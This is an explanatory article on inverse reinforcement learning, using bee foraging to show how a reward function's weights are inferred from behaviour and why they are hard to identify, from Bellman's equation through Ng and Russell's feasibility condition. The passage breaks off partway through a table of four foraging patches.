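# Inferring a reward function from expert behaviour, and why the weights of several attributes are hard to identify

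## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which reward function an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour and a model of its environment. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation, and a higher number means a better outcome for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats reinforcement learning as a mapping from reward functions to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping.

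The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gives a foraging bee as one example. A bee leaves the hive for nectar, but flying takes time and energy, and wind or a predator can make a rich patch a bad choice. A biologist can film the trips and list the quantities that plausibly matter, but the film doesn't show how much each one matters to the bee. IRL tries to infer those weights from the bee's choices.

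### A foraging trip as a decision process

Most of the literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework dating to work by Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960. Its parts are easy to find in a foraging trip.

A state is a full description of one moment, including where the bee is, how much nectar it carries and how hard the wind blows. An action is something the bee can do in that state, such as flying to the clover, feeding or heading home. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the bee ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If a patch is empty because the bee drained it ten minutes ago, the state has to include that earlier visit.

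The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, nectar two steps away counts for 0.81 times as much as the same nectar now.

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. Its value is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect when it starts in state s and follows the policy from then on:

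V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The E stands for an average over all possible random outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

In an invented example, a bee at the hive can visit one of two patches, and each step lasts a minute. The clover is one minute away. Four times in five it holds 10 units of nectar, and otherwise another insect has emptied it. The heather is two minutes away and always holds 12 units. Feeding takes one step, after which the bee flies home and the trip ends. The reward is 1 for each unit of nectar and −1 for each minute in the air. With γ = 0.9, the clover trip has the value −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 = 5.39, where 8 is the average nectar yield. The heather trip has the value −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 12 − 0.73 − 0.66 = 6.43, so an optimal bee flies to the heather. With γ = 0.7, the values are 4.11 for the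 clover and 3.60 for the heather, so an optimal bee flies to the clover. The nectar and the flying are the same as before, but the heather's nectar comes a minute later, and a more impatient bee discounts it enough to prefer the clover.

With thousands of states, comparing whole plans one by one is hopeless. Bellman's equation avoids it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

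In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and that an optimal policy takes an action that reaches the maximum in each state. In the forward problem, we know the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward, and can compute the best behaviour from them.

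### The problem turned round

A biologist can observe an animal's behaviour but not the reward function behind it. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body.

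Each item on that list prevents a particular misreading. If a bee only flies on still days, its trips don't show how strongly it prefers to avoid wind. If it lands beside a spider it could not see, the landing is not evidence that it disregards spiders. A bee may fly home because its crop (the stomach in which it carries nectar) is full, but an observer who does not know how much a crop holds might conclude that the bee cares little for nectar.

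*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the version that most technical work uses. The observed agent is called the expert, and the observer is called the learner. The learner has an MDP without its reward function and a set of trajectories. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode, here one foraging trip. The learner has to find the reward function that best explains these trajectories. This version doesn't list sensory inputs separately, as Russell does, because it assumes that the expert knows which state it is in and that the learner has a perfect record of that state. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold fully for a wild insect.

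The learner may also know more or less about the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell first treat the case in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visited. They then treat the case in which the learner has only a finite set of trajectories, which they regard as more realistic. Fieldwork always provides only a finite set. In both cases, many different rewards can fit the same record, which makes it hard to say which one "best explains" it.

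### Weights and exchange rates

Without further structure, the unknown reward is a separate number for every pair of state and action. A modest model with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 of them. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities:

R(s, a) = w₁·(attribute 1) + w₂·(attribute 2) + … + w_k·(attribute k).

An attribute (a "feature" in the technical literature) is one such quantity, for instance the nectar collected or the minutes flown in that step. A weight is the number that multiplies it, positive for things the agent seeks and negative for things it avoids. In the example above, the weights were 1 for nectar and −1 for flight time. There are now only k unknown numbers instead of thousands.

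A linear reward can still represent nonlinear preferences. If a second unit of nectar is worth less to the bee than the first, the modeller can add an attribute such as the square of the nectar collected, and the reward stays linear in the weights. Arora and Doshi also list neural networks among the forms that researchers use for the reward, but a network lacks the small set of easily interpreted weights that a biologist would want.

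A single weight is meaningful only relative to the other weights, because doubling every weight doubles the value of every policy and changes no choice. The ratio of two weights, or exchange rate, stays the same and measures how much of one attribute the agent would give up for a unit of another. If nectar has weight 2 and flight time in minutes has weight −3, an extra minute of flight lowers the bee's reward by as much as 1.5 units of nectar raise it.

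Exchange rates are also what choices bear on. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a trip is the same weighted sum applied to the trip's discounted totals of nectar and flight time. The two patches from before then look like this:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clover trip: nectar, flight time | 7.20, 1.81 | 5.60, 1.49 |
| Heather trip: nectar, flight time | 9.72, 3.29 | 5.88, 2.28 |
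| Bee prefers the heather if a minute of flight costs it less than | 1.71 units of nectar | 0.35 units of nectar |

In the first column, the heather trip brings 2.52 more units of nectar for 1.48 more minutes of flight, or about 1.7 units per extra minute. An observer who sees an optimal bee fly to the heather can conclude that its exchange rate is at most about 1.7, but can't determine the exact rate from that choice.

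In the second column, the bee discounts more steeply, and the same flight to the heather implies a limit almost five times lower. An observer who assumes the wrong γ will therefore misread the exchange rate, even with a perfect record of every trip. Rawat and Rust note that economists working on the same problem often take the discount factor as known, although some estimate it.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

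A learner who wants to predict a bee's behaviour, or to build a robot that forages like one, could skip the reward and use imitation learning to fit the policy directly. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, an algorithm learns from pairs of states and actions to predict the action from the state, as it would learn to predict a label from a picture. It doesn't need to assume that the actions were good. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) uses imitation learning to reproduce and forecast the choices of individual real bees. One of the quantities its model fits is a memory length, the number of most recent observations on which a bee's next choice depends.

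The main reason to recover the reward is that it can still apply when the environment changes. Suppose a farmer mows the clover and sows borage a minute's flight further away. A copied policy has no entry for borage, but a learner that knows the bee's reward weights can add the new patch to the model, solve Bellman's equation again and predict what the bee will do. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. A reward function can also be more compact than a policy, since five weights can replace a table of thousands of choices. Ng and Russell write, in a line that Rawat and Rust quote, that "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

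Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rates have varied so little that past behaviour alone gives almost no basis for predicting what people would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022. They estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Their model implied that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

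However, this advantage depends on recovering the expert's true reward. A different reward that fits the old behaviour can give wrong predictions once the environment changes, so a learner who infers it may do no better than one who copied the expert.

### The two purposes

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for a recovered reward. One is scientific, as a model of what an animal or a person is pursuing. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as the standard examples.

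The other use is engineering. Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw in chess, which reinforcement learning can then maximise. Driving has no such score. Arora and Doshi consider a car that has to merge into dense traffic. A designer might reward it for matching the speed of the car beside it, but a good merge also requires a safe distance from other cars. The designer therefore adds a term for distance, has to decide how to weight it against speed, and ends up tuning by trial and error. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng argued for learning from an expert instead because people can drive but have trouble writing down how the different things they want from driving should trade off.

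Engineers have since applied the idea to problems with many attributes. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which engineers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 attributes of helicopter flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, reflecting how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes computed from this reward improved a measure of overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

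The two purposes require different results. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that the behaviour it produces will still score close to the expert's under that function. That is enough for flying a helicopter. A biologist who wants to know how much a minute of flight lowers a bee's reward needs the weights themselves, which a good imitation of the bee does not reveal.

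### Older versions of the problem

Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objective would make a given control rule optimal for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and this work became inverse optimal control. In econometrics, John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987. Rawat and Rust show that his model and a leading family of IRL methods give the same formula for choice probabilities.

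### What the basic version assumes

The textbook form of IRL rests on three strong assumptions, and real bees strain all of them.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way assumes that the expert is optimal. An optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state, so a bee should make the same choice each time it meets the same situation. Real decision makers often choose differently. Rawat and Rust describe how economists explain this: they suppose that the agent also responds to something the observer cannot record, so a perfectly consistent choice looks random to the observer. Another possibility is that the agent makes mistakes.

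The learner and the expert must also both know the dynamics (the transition probabilities). Economists call the assumption about the expert "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the true probabilities. A bee that has not yet discovered the heather will keep visiting the clover because it knows of nothing better. An observer who assumes the bee has full knowledge will infer from the same visits that it hates flying.

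Finally, the attributes are assumed to be known, with only their weights missing. This may be the easiest assumption to overlook, because a wrong list still produces an answer. Suppose the biologist leaves out wind, and the bees avoid a distant patch because the route is exposed to it. The fitted weights will then attribute the avoidance to whichever listed attribute correlates with exposure, most likely flight time, and the bees will appear to mind long flights more than they do.

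## Why can the weights in a bee's reward not be fixed in advance?

Neuroscientists modelled bees as reward-seeking learners before anyone posed the problem of IRL, but they assumed a reward rather than inferring one. The best-known example is a 1995 *Nature* paper by Read Montague, Peter Dayan and two colleagues. According to Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* (2026), their computer model showed how signals from a single identified neuron could help a bee learn which sights and smells are worth pursuing.

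An earlier version of the model, by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1993), specifies a reward that depends only on nectar volume. The reward saturates, so each extra microlitre adds less than the one before. The model bee predicts the reward for each flower colour, corrects that prediction after every visit, and tends to choose the colour with the higher prediction.

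The model was tested against an experiment on bumblebees by the ecologist Leslie Real. Every blue artificial flower held 2 µl of nectar. A third of the yellow ones held 6 µl and the rest were empty, so both colours averaged 2 µl, yet the bees made 85 per cent of their visits to blue. A saturating reward, which rises more slowly as the amount of nectar increases, can explain this. If 2 µl were worth 0.5 to the bee and 6 µl were worth 0.9 (invented numbers), an average yellow flower would be worth only 0.3. The model bees made 83 per cent of their visits to blue. When the colours were swapped, blue's share of visits fell to 23 per cent for the real bees and 20 per cent for the model.

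That is a close fit, but it doesn't establish the reward function. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar network in which the reward was the amount of nectar, with no saturation. Its learning rules evolved over 500 generations, with simulated bees selected only for the nectar they gathered, and the evolved bees still avoided variable flowers. A bee that relies heavily on its latest visit will rate yellow flowers near zero two times out of three, even if it values every microlitre equally.

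A third explanation involves time. Cartar and Dill, in *Why are bumble bees risk-sensitive foragers?*, note that Harder and Real (1987) traced the bees' caution to maximising the net rate of energy return at each flower. A large drop takes longer to drink, so 6 µl doesn't give three times the rate of 2 µl. Montague and colleagues took their saturating curve from the same 1987 work. If this explanation is right, they built a trade-off between nectar and time into the reward without giving time its own weight.

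In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell objected to assuming an animal's reward function in this way. They held that it should be determined from evidence. When the reward has several attributes, as in their bee example, they saw no way to work out the relative weights beforehand.

### Units, ranges and signs

Nectar is measured in microlitres, flight in minutes or metres, wind in metres per second and predation as a chance of death. These measurements don't determine how many microlitres of nectar would compensate a bee for a one-in-a-thousand risk of being eaten.

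The size of a weight also depends on the unit. A weight of −3 per minute of flight expresses the same preference as −0.05 per second. So we cannot conclude from weights of 2 for nectar and −3 for flight time that a bee "cares more about time".

A common remedy is to rescale every attribute so that 0 is its worst level and 1 its best. In Panchal's lecture notes, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, the weight of an attribute is then the gain from moving it from worst to best while the others stay at their worst. This removes the units but makes the weight depend on the attribute's range. Suppose a bee gives up 1.5 units of nectar to save a minute, patches hold between 0 and 30 units, and flights last up to 10 minutes. The full range of nectar is worth 30 units and the full range of flight time 15, so the weights are two thirds and one third. If the biologist adds a patch 40 minutes away, the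 range of flight time is worth 60 units and the weights swap, even though the bee's preferences haven't changed.

Even the sign of a weight can be hard to predict. In *Going against the flow*, Combes, Gravish and Gagliardi found that bumblebees given a choice in a flight tunnel preferred to fly upwind, although one would expect headwinds to have a negative weight.

### The weighted sum is already an assumption

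So far we have assumed that a weighted sum can represent the bee's preferences and that only the weights are unknown. Decision theorists have worked out when the first assumption holds. The standard treatment is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which Panchal's notes follow.

For choices under uncertainty, an agent's utility is a sum of one function per attribute only if its preferences satisfy additive independence, which means that only the odds of each attribute taken separately matter, not how the attributes occur together. To test this, suppose a bee can choose between two gambles. The first gives it an even chance of landing on a rich patch with a spider or a poor patch without one. The second gives it an even chance of a rich patch without a spider or a poor patch with one. Both gambles give a one-in-two chance of the rich patch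 and a one-in-two chance of the spider, so any weighted sum scores them equally. Conversely, if the agent is indifferent between two such gambles for every choice of levels, its utility is a sum of one function per attribute.

Suppose the rich patch yields 30 mg of sugar and the poor one 10 mg, and the spider kills one visitor in ten, whose load never reaches the hive. Both gambles give the bee an equal chance of visiting either patch, but the spider is at the rich patch in the first and at the poor patch in the second. The first gamble delivers 18.5 mg on average and the second 19.5 mg. A bee that maximises delivered sugar prefers the second, because the colony loses more sugar when the spider kills a bee carrying a larger load.

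A weaker condition allows for this. Two attributes are mutually utility independent if the agent's preferences among gambles on either one do not depend on the level of the other. The utility then has the form

u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + k₁₂·u₁·u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are functions of one attribute each and the last term captures their interaction. If k₁₂ is positive, the attributes are complements, as nectar and safety are here. If it is negative, they are substitutes. The plain sum is the special case k₁₂ = 0, as Keeney had shown in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971).

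When outcomes are certain, the usual condition is mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines this to mean that trade-offs among any of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. The bee would have to trade nectar against flight time at the same rate on a still day as in a gale. That seems doubtful if a minute of flight in a gale burns more sugar.

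A modeller can correct the sum by adding products of attributes, such as wind speed times minutes flown, but five attributes have ten pairs, and each product adds another unknown weight. A neater way to handle predators is to treat death as a state in which the bee collects nothing more. The loss from being killed by a spider is then all the nectar the bee would have gathered later. This loss no longer needs a weight, but it varies with how long the bee would otherwise have lived and how rich its surroundings are.

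### Could evolution have fixed the weights?

A biologist might answer that natural selection has already done the weighing. Bees that traded nectar against time badly left fewer descendants, so living bees should maximise whatever quantity best predicts reproductive success. Biologists call this quantity the currency. The usual candidate is the net rate of energy intake, which Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, write as

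N = (E − C) / T,

where E is the energy gained, C the energy spent and T the time taken. The argument for it is that a colony's success depends heavily on how much nectar its workers bring in, and that they have limited time to do so.

Measuring a bee's reward in energy is the best reply to Ng and Russell. Distance and wind are no longer separate attributes, because they matter only through the energy and time they use up. Nectar and flight can both be measured in joules, so a joule used in flight cancels a joule gained from nectar. This still leaves out predation, but otherwise there seem to be no free weights left.

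The weights cannot be fixed in advance because the bee's currency divides gain by time. Let G be the net gain from a trip and T its duration, so that the currency is G/T, and let ρ be the highest value of G/T for any available trip. Every trip has G/T ≤ ρ, and multiplying by T gives G − ρT ≤ 0, with equality for the best trip. The trip with the best ratio therefore also has the highest weighted sum G − ρT, in which gain has weight 1 and time has weight −ρ. Since ρ is the best attainable ratio, the weight on time depends on what the environment offers.

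A bee might have a choice of two trips, one yielding 30 mg of sugar in 20 minutes and the other 20 mg in 12 minutes (ignoring the energy used in flight). On some days the bee has to wait 10 minutes at the hive after each trip before another worker takes its load.

| | No delay | 10-minute delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of the 30 mg trip | 1.50 mg per minute | 1.00 mg per minute |
| Rate of the 20 mg trip | 1.67 mg per minute | 0.91 mg per minute |
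| Cost of a minute (ρ) | 1.67 mg | 1.00 mg |
| Weighted sum, 30 mg trip | −3.3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 20 mg trip | 0 | −2.0 |

The delay changes the best trip from 20 mg to 30 mg, and reduces what the bee gives up by spending another minute from 1.67 mg to 1.0 mg.

In both columns, the longer trip brings 10 mg more sugar for 8 more minutes, or 1.25 mg per extra minute. The bee chooses the longer trip on only one of the two days. An observer who assumed fixed weights would conclude that the bee was inconsistent or that its preferences had changed, although it maximises sugar per minute on both days. Its choice changes at a delay of four minutes, where both trips earn 1.25 mg per minute.

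Foraging theorists know the same effect. In a model from the textbook Stewart Calculus, the optimal time to stay on each flower increases with the travel time between flowers. Longer travel lowers the best attainable rate of nectar collection, so a bee forgoes less nectar elsewhere by staying another minute, and it does better to collect more of what remains in the flower.

This limits how well a recovered reward carries over to a new environment. A weight of −1.67 mg per minute, correctly inferred at a hive without delays, gives the wrong prediction at a hive with delays. A modeller could avoid the problem by making sugar per minute the objective and recomputing the weight on time for each environment, but only if they already knew that the bee maximised this ratio.

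### Two currencies for bumblebees

The main rival to net rate is efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent:

Q = E / C.

By the same derivation, maximising Q is the same as maximising E − qC, where q is the best attainable efficiency. Time has no weight of its own, and each unit of energy spent counts q times as much as a unit gained. In one set of bumblebee data that Charlton and Houston use, q is 11.7. Net rate implies very different weights, because a unit of energy spent counts the same as a unit gained and time has the weight −ρ.

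To test whether such different rewards would produce visibly different behaviour, Charlton and Houston reworked the models from four classic field studies of bumblebees to predict what an efficiency maximiser would do. The standard textbook by Stephens and Krebs (1986) cites all four studies as examples of net-rate maximising.

In the first study, Best and Bierzychudek (1982) watched bumblebees on foxgloves, where the nectar reward declines from the bottom of the stem upwards. A net-rate maximiser should leave for another plant after the fourth flower position, and an efficiency maximiser after the fifth. The bees left after position 4.55 on average, between the two predictions. Plausible changes to the measured quantities move the net-rate prediction to 5 and the efficiency prediction anywhere from 4 to 6, so the observed mean favours neither.

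Hodges (1981) asked how much nectar the first flower on a larkspur must hold for a bee to try another on the same plant. The critical volume is 0.25 µl under net rate and 0.19 µl under efficiency. Hodges filled the bottom flowers with 0, 0.5 or 1.5 µl, and significantly more bees stayed when there was at least 0.5 µl than when there was none. Both currencies predict that result. Only a volume between 0.19 and 0.25 µl would have distinguished them, but Hodges wasn't comparing currencies, so he had no reason to test one.

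The other two studies are by Pyke. In 1980 he reasoned that bees free to move between two patches should even out the net rates in them, and he found no significant difference between the patches in either of two years. Efficiency should even out in the same way, and it nearly did in 1977, when the gap was 0.04. In 1978 the gap was 0.48, but the published data don't allow a test of whether that was due to chance.

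Pyke's 1979 study compared six rules for moving between flowers on one stem, such as visiting them in sequence or always going to the nearest flower not yet visited. Four of the rules have the same net rate (0.107) and efficiency (11.7) as the bees' actual movements. The other two send the bee back to flowers it has already visited, which lowers both measures. Gross rate, which ignores the energy spent, ranks the rules in the same way, so more observations of bees choosing among these options would not distinguish the three measures.

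Charlton and Houston propose changing the energy content of the food to test whether a bee maximises net rate or efficiency. If every flower's sugar doubles, every option's efficiency also doubles, so the ranking by efficiency stays the same, but the ranking by net rate can change. Suppose a fast trip gains 10 units of energy, spends 4 and takes 10 minutes, while a slow trip gains 10, spends 2 and takes 12 minutes. The slow trip has the better net rate, 0.67 against 0.60. With twice the sugar, the fast trip does, 1.6 against 1.5. A bee that maximises net rate should therefore switch to the fast trip, while one that maximises efficiency should keep taking the slow one.

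The test is attractive because it needs only a direction of change, not exact metabolic rates. However, it needs options with substantial energy costs. Where bees gain almost twelve times the energy they spend, as in Pyke's 1979 data, doubling the sugar roughly doubles every net rate as well, so the ranking hardly changes. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) also point out in *Honeybee economics* that the liquid's viscosity rises exponentially with sugar concentration. If richer food takes longer to drink, the bee burns more energy while drinking, and the efficiencies no longer double exactly.

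### The honeybee evidence

The case for efficiency is stronger for honeybees. In 1985 Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston reported that honeybees maximise efficiency by going home with their crops only partly full. Flying with a heavier load uses more energy, so at some point another drop of nectar adds too little energy to justify carrying it. Charlton and Houston write that efficiency predicted the behaviour better than net rate did, and that the difference was easier to detect because the measurements were much finer than in the bumblebee studies.

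It is less clear why selection should favour efficiency. One suggestion is that a worker can spend only a fixed amount of energy on flight in its lifetime. Its lifetime gain is then that amount multiplied by E/C, so the most efficient bee brings home the most. But Charlton and Houston caution that this does not necessarily maximise the rate at which the colony produces new workers. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) propose another limit, on the total number of wingbeats. Bees with damaged wings beat them faster, so they use up more of that total in each second of searching, and the model predicts that they should accept flower heads with fewer flowers. The predicted relation between wing damage and choosiness was close to the one in field data. Each proposal assumes that a different resource runs out first, and each penalises a different attribute.

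Stabentheiner and Kovac measured honeybees' energy use and intake together. They trained 22 marked bees to drink sugar solution in a small chamber, calculated the energy each bee spent from the carbon dioxide it gave off, and weighed each bee before and after drinking. Across 504 visits, the solution flowed either without limit or at only 15 µl per minute.

With unlimited flow, the bees spent energy to save time. In the shade they kept producing about 60 milliwatts of heat as the air warmed to around 29 °C, although the warmer air would have let them produce less. Their bodies grew hotter and they drank faster. With limited flow, they cut their heat production as the air warmed. Stabentheiner and Kovac call the two strategies "time is honey" and "save the honey", and conclude that bees maximise intake rate when they can and switch to efficiency when the food source limits their intake.

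The bees do switch behaviour, but they may do so without switching currency. When the flow is fixed, a hotter bee can't drink any faster, so it can't change E or T. It can raise its net rate, (E − C)/T, only by lowering C, which also raises E/C. So a bee that always maximised net rate would save heat under limited flow too. The unlimited condition doesn't cleanly separate the currencies either, because faster drinking shortened the visits and reduced the energy spent on each one.

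The study also failed to confirm the 1985 explanation for partly filled crops. Efficiency at the feeder did not change with the volume a bee drank when the flow was limited, and it rose with volume when the flow was unlimited, so leaving early brought no benefit. These figures cover only the stay at the feeder, which stood 10 to 20 metres from the hives. They barely reflect the energy a bee spends carrying a load over a long flight, which is central to the argument for leaving early.

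The currency may change even for a single bee. Stabentheiner and Kovac note that foragers' energy expenditure also depends on demand in the hive, and Charlton and Houston add that the colony's condition, its size and the time of year may all change which currency predicts best. To derive the weights from a currency, a biologist would first have to infer from the bee's choices which currency it is using that day.

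## Which reward functions make an observed trip optimal?

To infer a bee's reward function from its choices, a biologist needs a way to test whether those choices would be optimal under a candidate reward function. Ng and Russell gave such a test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for environments with finitely many states and an observer who knows the bee's whole policy. A reward function passes the test if and only if it makes the policy optimal.

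### Deriving the condition

In the simplest version, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the expert's policy π picks one action in each state. The column vectors R and V list each state's reward and its value under π. Each row of the matrix P_π lists the probabilities of the next state from one state when the bee follows π. P_a is the corresponding matrix for a bee that takes action a in every state.

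For a fixed policy, Bellman's equation needs no maximum. Written for all states at once, it is

V = R + γP_πV.

Collecting the V terms on the left gives (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The inverse of I − γP_π exists whenever γ is below 1, because the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … then converges to it. Each entry is the expected discounted number of visits that a bee starting in one state makes to another.

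Now suppose the bee departs from its policy for a single step. In state s it takes action a, and afterwards it follows π again. It collects R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_aV for state s, where following π throughout would have brought R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_πV. If π is optimal, the departure cannot pay. R(s) appears on both sides and cancels, and dividing by γ leaves P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

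(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Songhwai Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, presents these steps as a chain of equivalences, so the policy is also optimal whenever the inequalities hold. Each inequality only rules out a gain from a departure that lasts one step, but together they imply that a bee can't gain from a longer detour either. If no single departure improves on V in any state, then V also satisfies Bellman's equation with the maximum included, whose only solution is the value of an optimal policy.

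Ng and Russell's condition needs far fewer comparisons than checking the expert's policy against every other policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, starts from the requirement that the expert's policy do at least as well as every other policy, which can make the number of inequalities grow exponentially. A model with 1,000 states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that pick one action per state, while Ng and Russell's condition needs only four inequalities per state, or 4,000 in all.

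### A hive and a flower

The smallest foraging problem has two states, hive and flower. In either state the bee can stay or fly to the other, and it always ends up in the state it chooses. The expert always chooses the flower.

Once at the flower, this bee stays for good, so V(flower) = R(flower)/(1 − γ). At the hive it collects the hive's reward once and then moves to the flower, so V(hive) = R(hive) + γR(flower)/(1 − γ). The alternative action leads to the hive from both states, and the condition P_πV ≥ P_aV becomes V(flower) ≥ V(hive) in each of them. Subtracting one value from the other gives

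V(flower) − V(hive) = R(flower) − R(hive),

so the condition reduces to R(flower) ≥ R(hive), whatever the discount factor.

The observer knows everything this bee would ever do, but has learned only one inequality between two unknown rewards. A reward of 1 at the flower and 0 at the hive satisfies it, as does a reward of a million at the flower and 0 at the hive. So does −1 at the flower and −100 at the hive, which describes a bee that dislikes both places but dislikes the hive far more. A reward of 0 in both states or 7 in both also satisfies it.

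Zero and constant rewards make the expert's behaviour optimal in every environment, because every policy then collects the same total. These solutions are mathematically valid, although The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls ones like the zero reward "just silly". If a bee were indifferent to everything, any behaviour would be optimal for it, including the behaviour the biologist filmed. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

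Fixing the size of the reward removes only some of the degenerate solutions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but still allows one spread evenly over all states and actions. Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than every alternative would exclude constant rewards, but also the true reward of a bee that is indifferent between two flowers.

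### The feasible set

The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the observed trip is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives that the expert may be optimising.

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, there is a recipe that produces every member of the set. Metelli and colleagues gave such a description in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts it to episodes of fixed length. Choose any number V(s) for each state. For each action that the expert doesn't take, choose a penalty A(s, a) of zero or more, and set the penalty for the expert's own action to zero. Then define

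R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − A(s, a).

Under this reward, taking action a and then following the expert's policy is worth V(s) − A(s, a). The expert's action is worth V(s) and no other action is worth more, so the expert's policy is optimal.

The resulting rewards can look very odd. In the hive-and-flower problem with γ = 0.9, take V(hive) = 0 and V(flower) = 10, with penalties of 5 for staying at the hive and 2 for leaving the flower. The recipe gives −9 for flying to the flower, −5 for staying at the hive, 1 for staying at the flower and 8 for flying home. The bee does best to fly to the flower and stay there, even though flying out has the lowest reward and flying home the highest. This is because every return to the hive leads to either another flight at −9 or a wait at −5.

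The V terms in the recipe are an example of potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal. With 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 unknown rewards. The recipe sets them using 1,000 values of V, which can be anything, and 4,000 penalties, which only have to be non-negative. So even complete knowledge of the policy constrains the rewards only by inequalities, not by any equation.

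The inequalities are linear, with zero on the right-hand side, so any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible, as is the sum of two feasible rewards. The feasible rewards therefore form a convex cone, which in two or three dimensions looks like a wedge with its tip at zero.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases. In the first, zero is the only feasible reward. In the second, there are nonzero feasible rewards, but all of them leave the expert's policy tied with some alternative. In the third, infinitely many rewards are feasible, and some make the expert's policy strictly best. The first case cannot arise under their assumption that each state has a separate reward, because a nonzero constant reward always makes the expert's policy optimal. It can arise when the reward is a weighted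 sum of attributes, because there may be no weights that produce a nonzero constant reward.

### Four patches and five attributes

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition in terms of weights. Let μ(s, a) be the attribute totals that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy. The value of that course is the weighted sum w·μ(s, a), so the expert's action a beats or equals an alternative b exactly when

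w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each rejected alternative gives one such inequality, which confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary through zero. The feasible set contains the weights that satisfy every inequality.

Suppose a bee at the hive can choose among four patches. Each row of the table describes a complete round trip, without discounting. Wind exposure is a score, and predator risk is the bee's chance of dying on the trip, in parts per thousand.

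| Patch | Sugar (mg) | Minutes | Kilometres | Wind exposure | Predator risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 36 | 26 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
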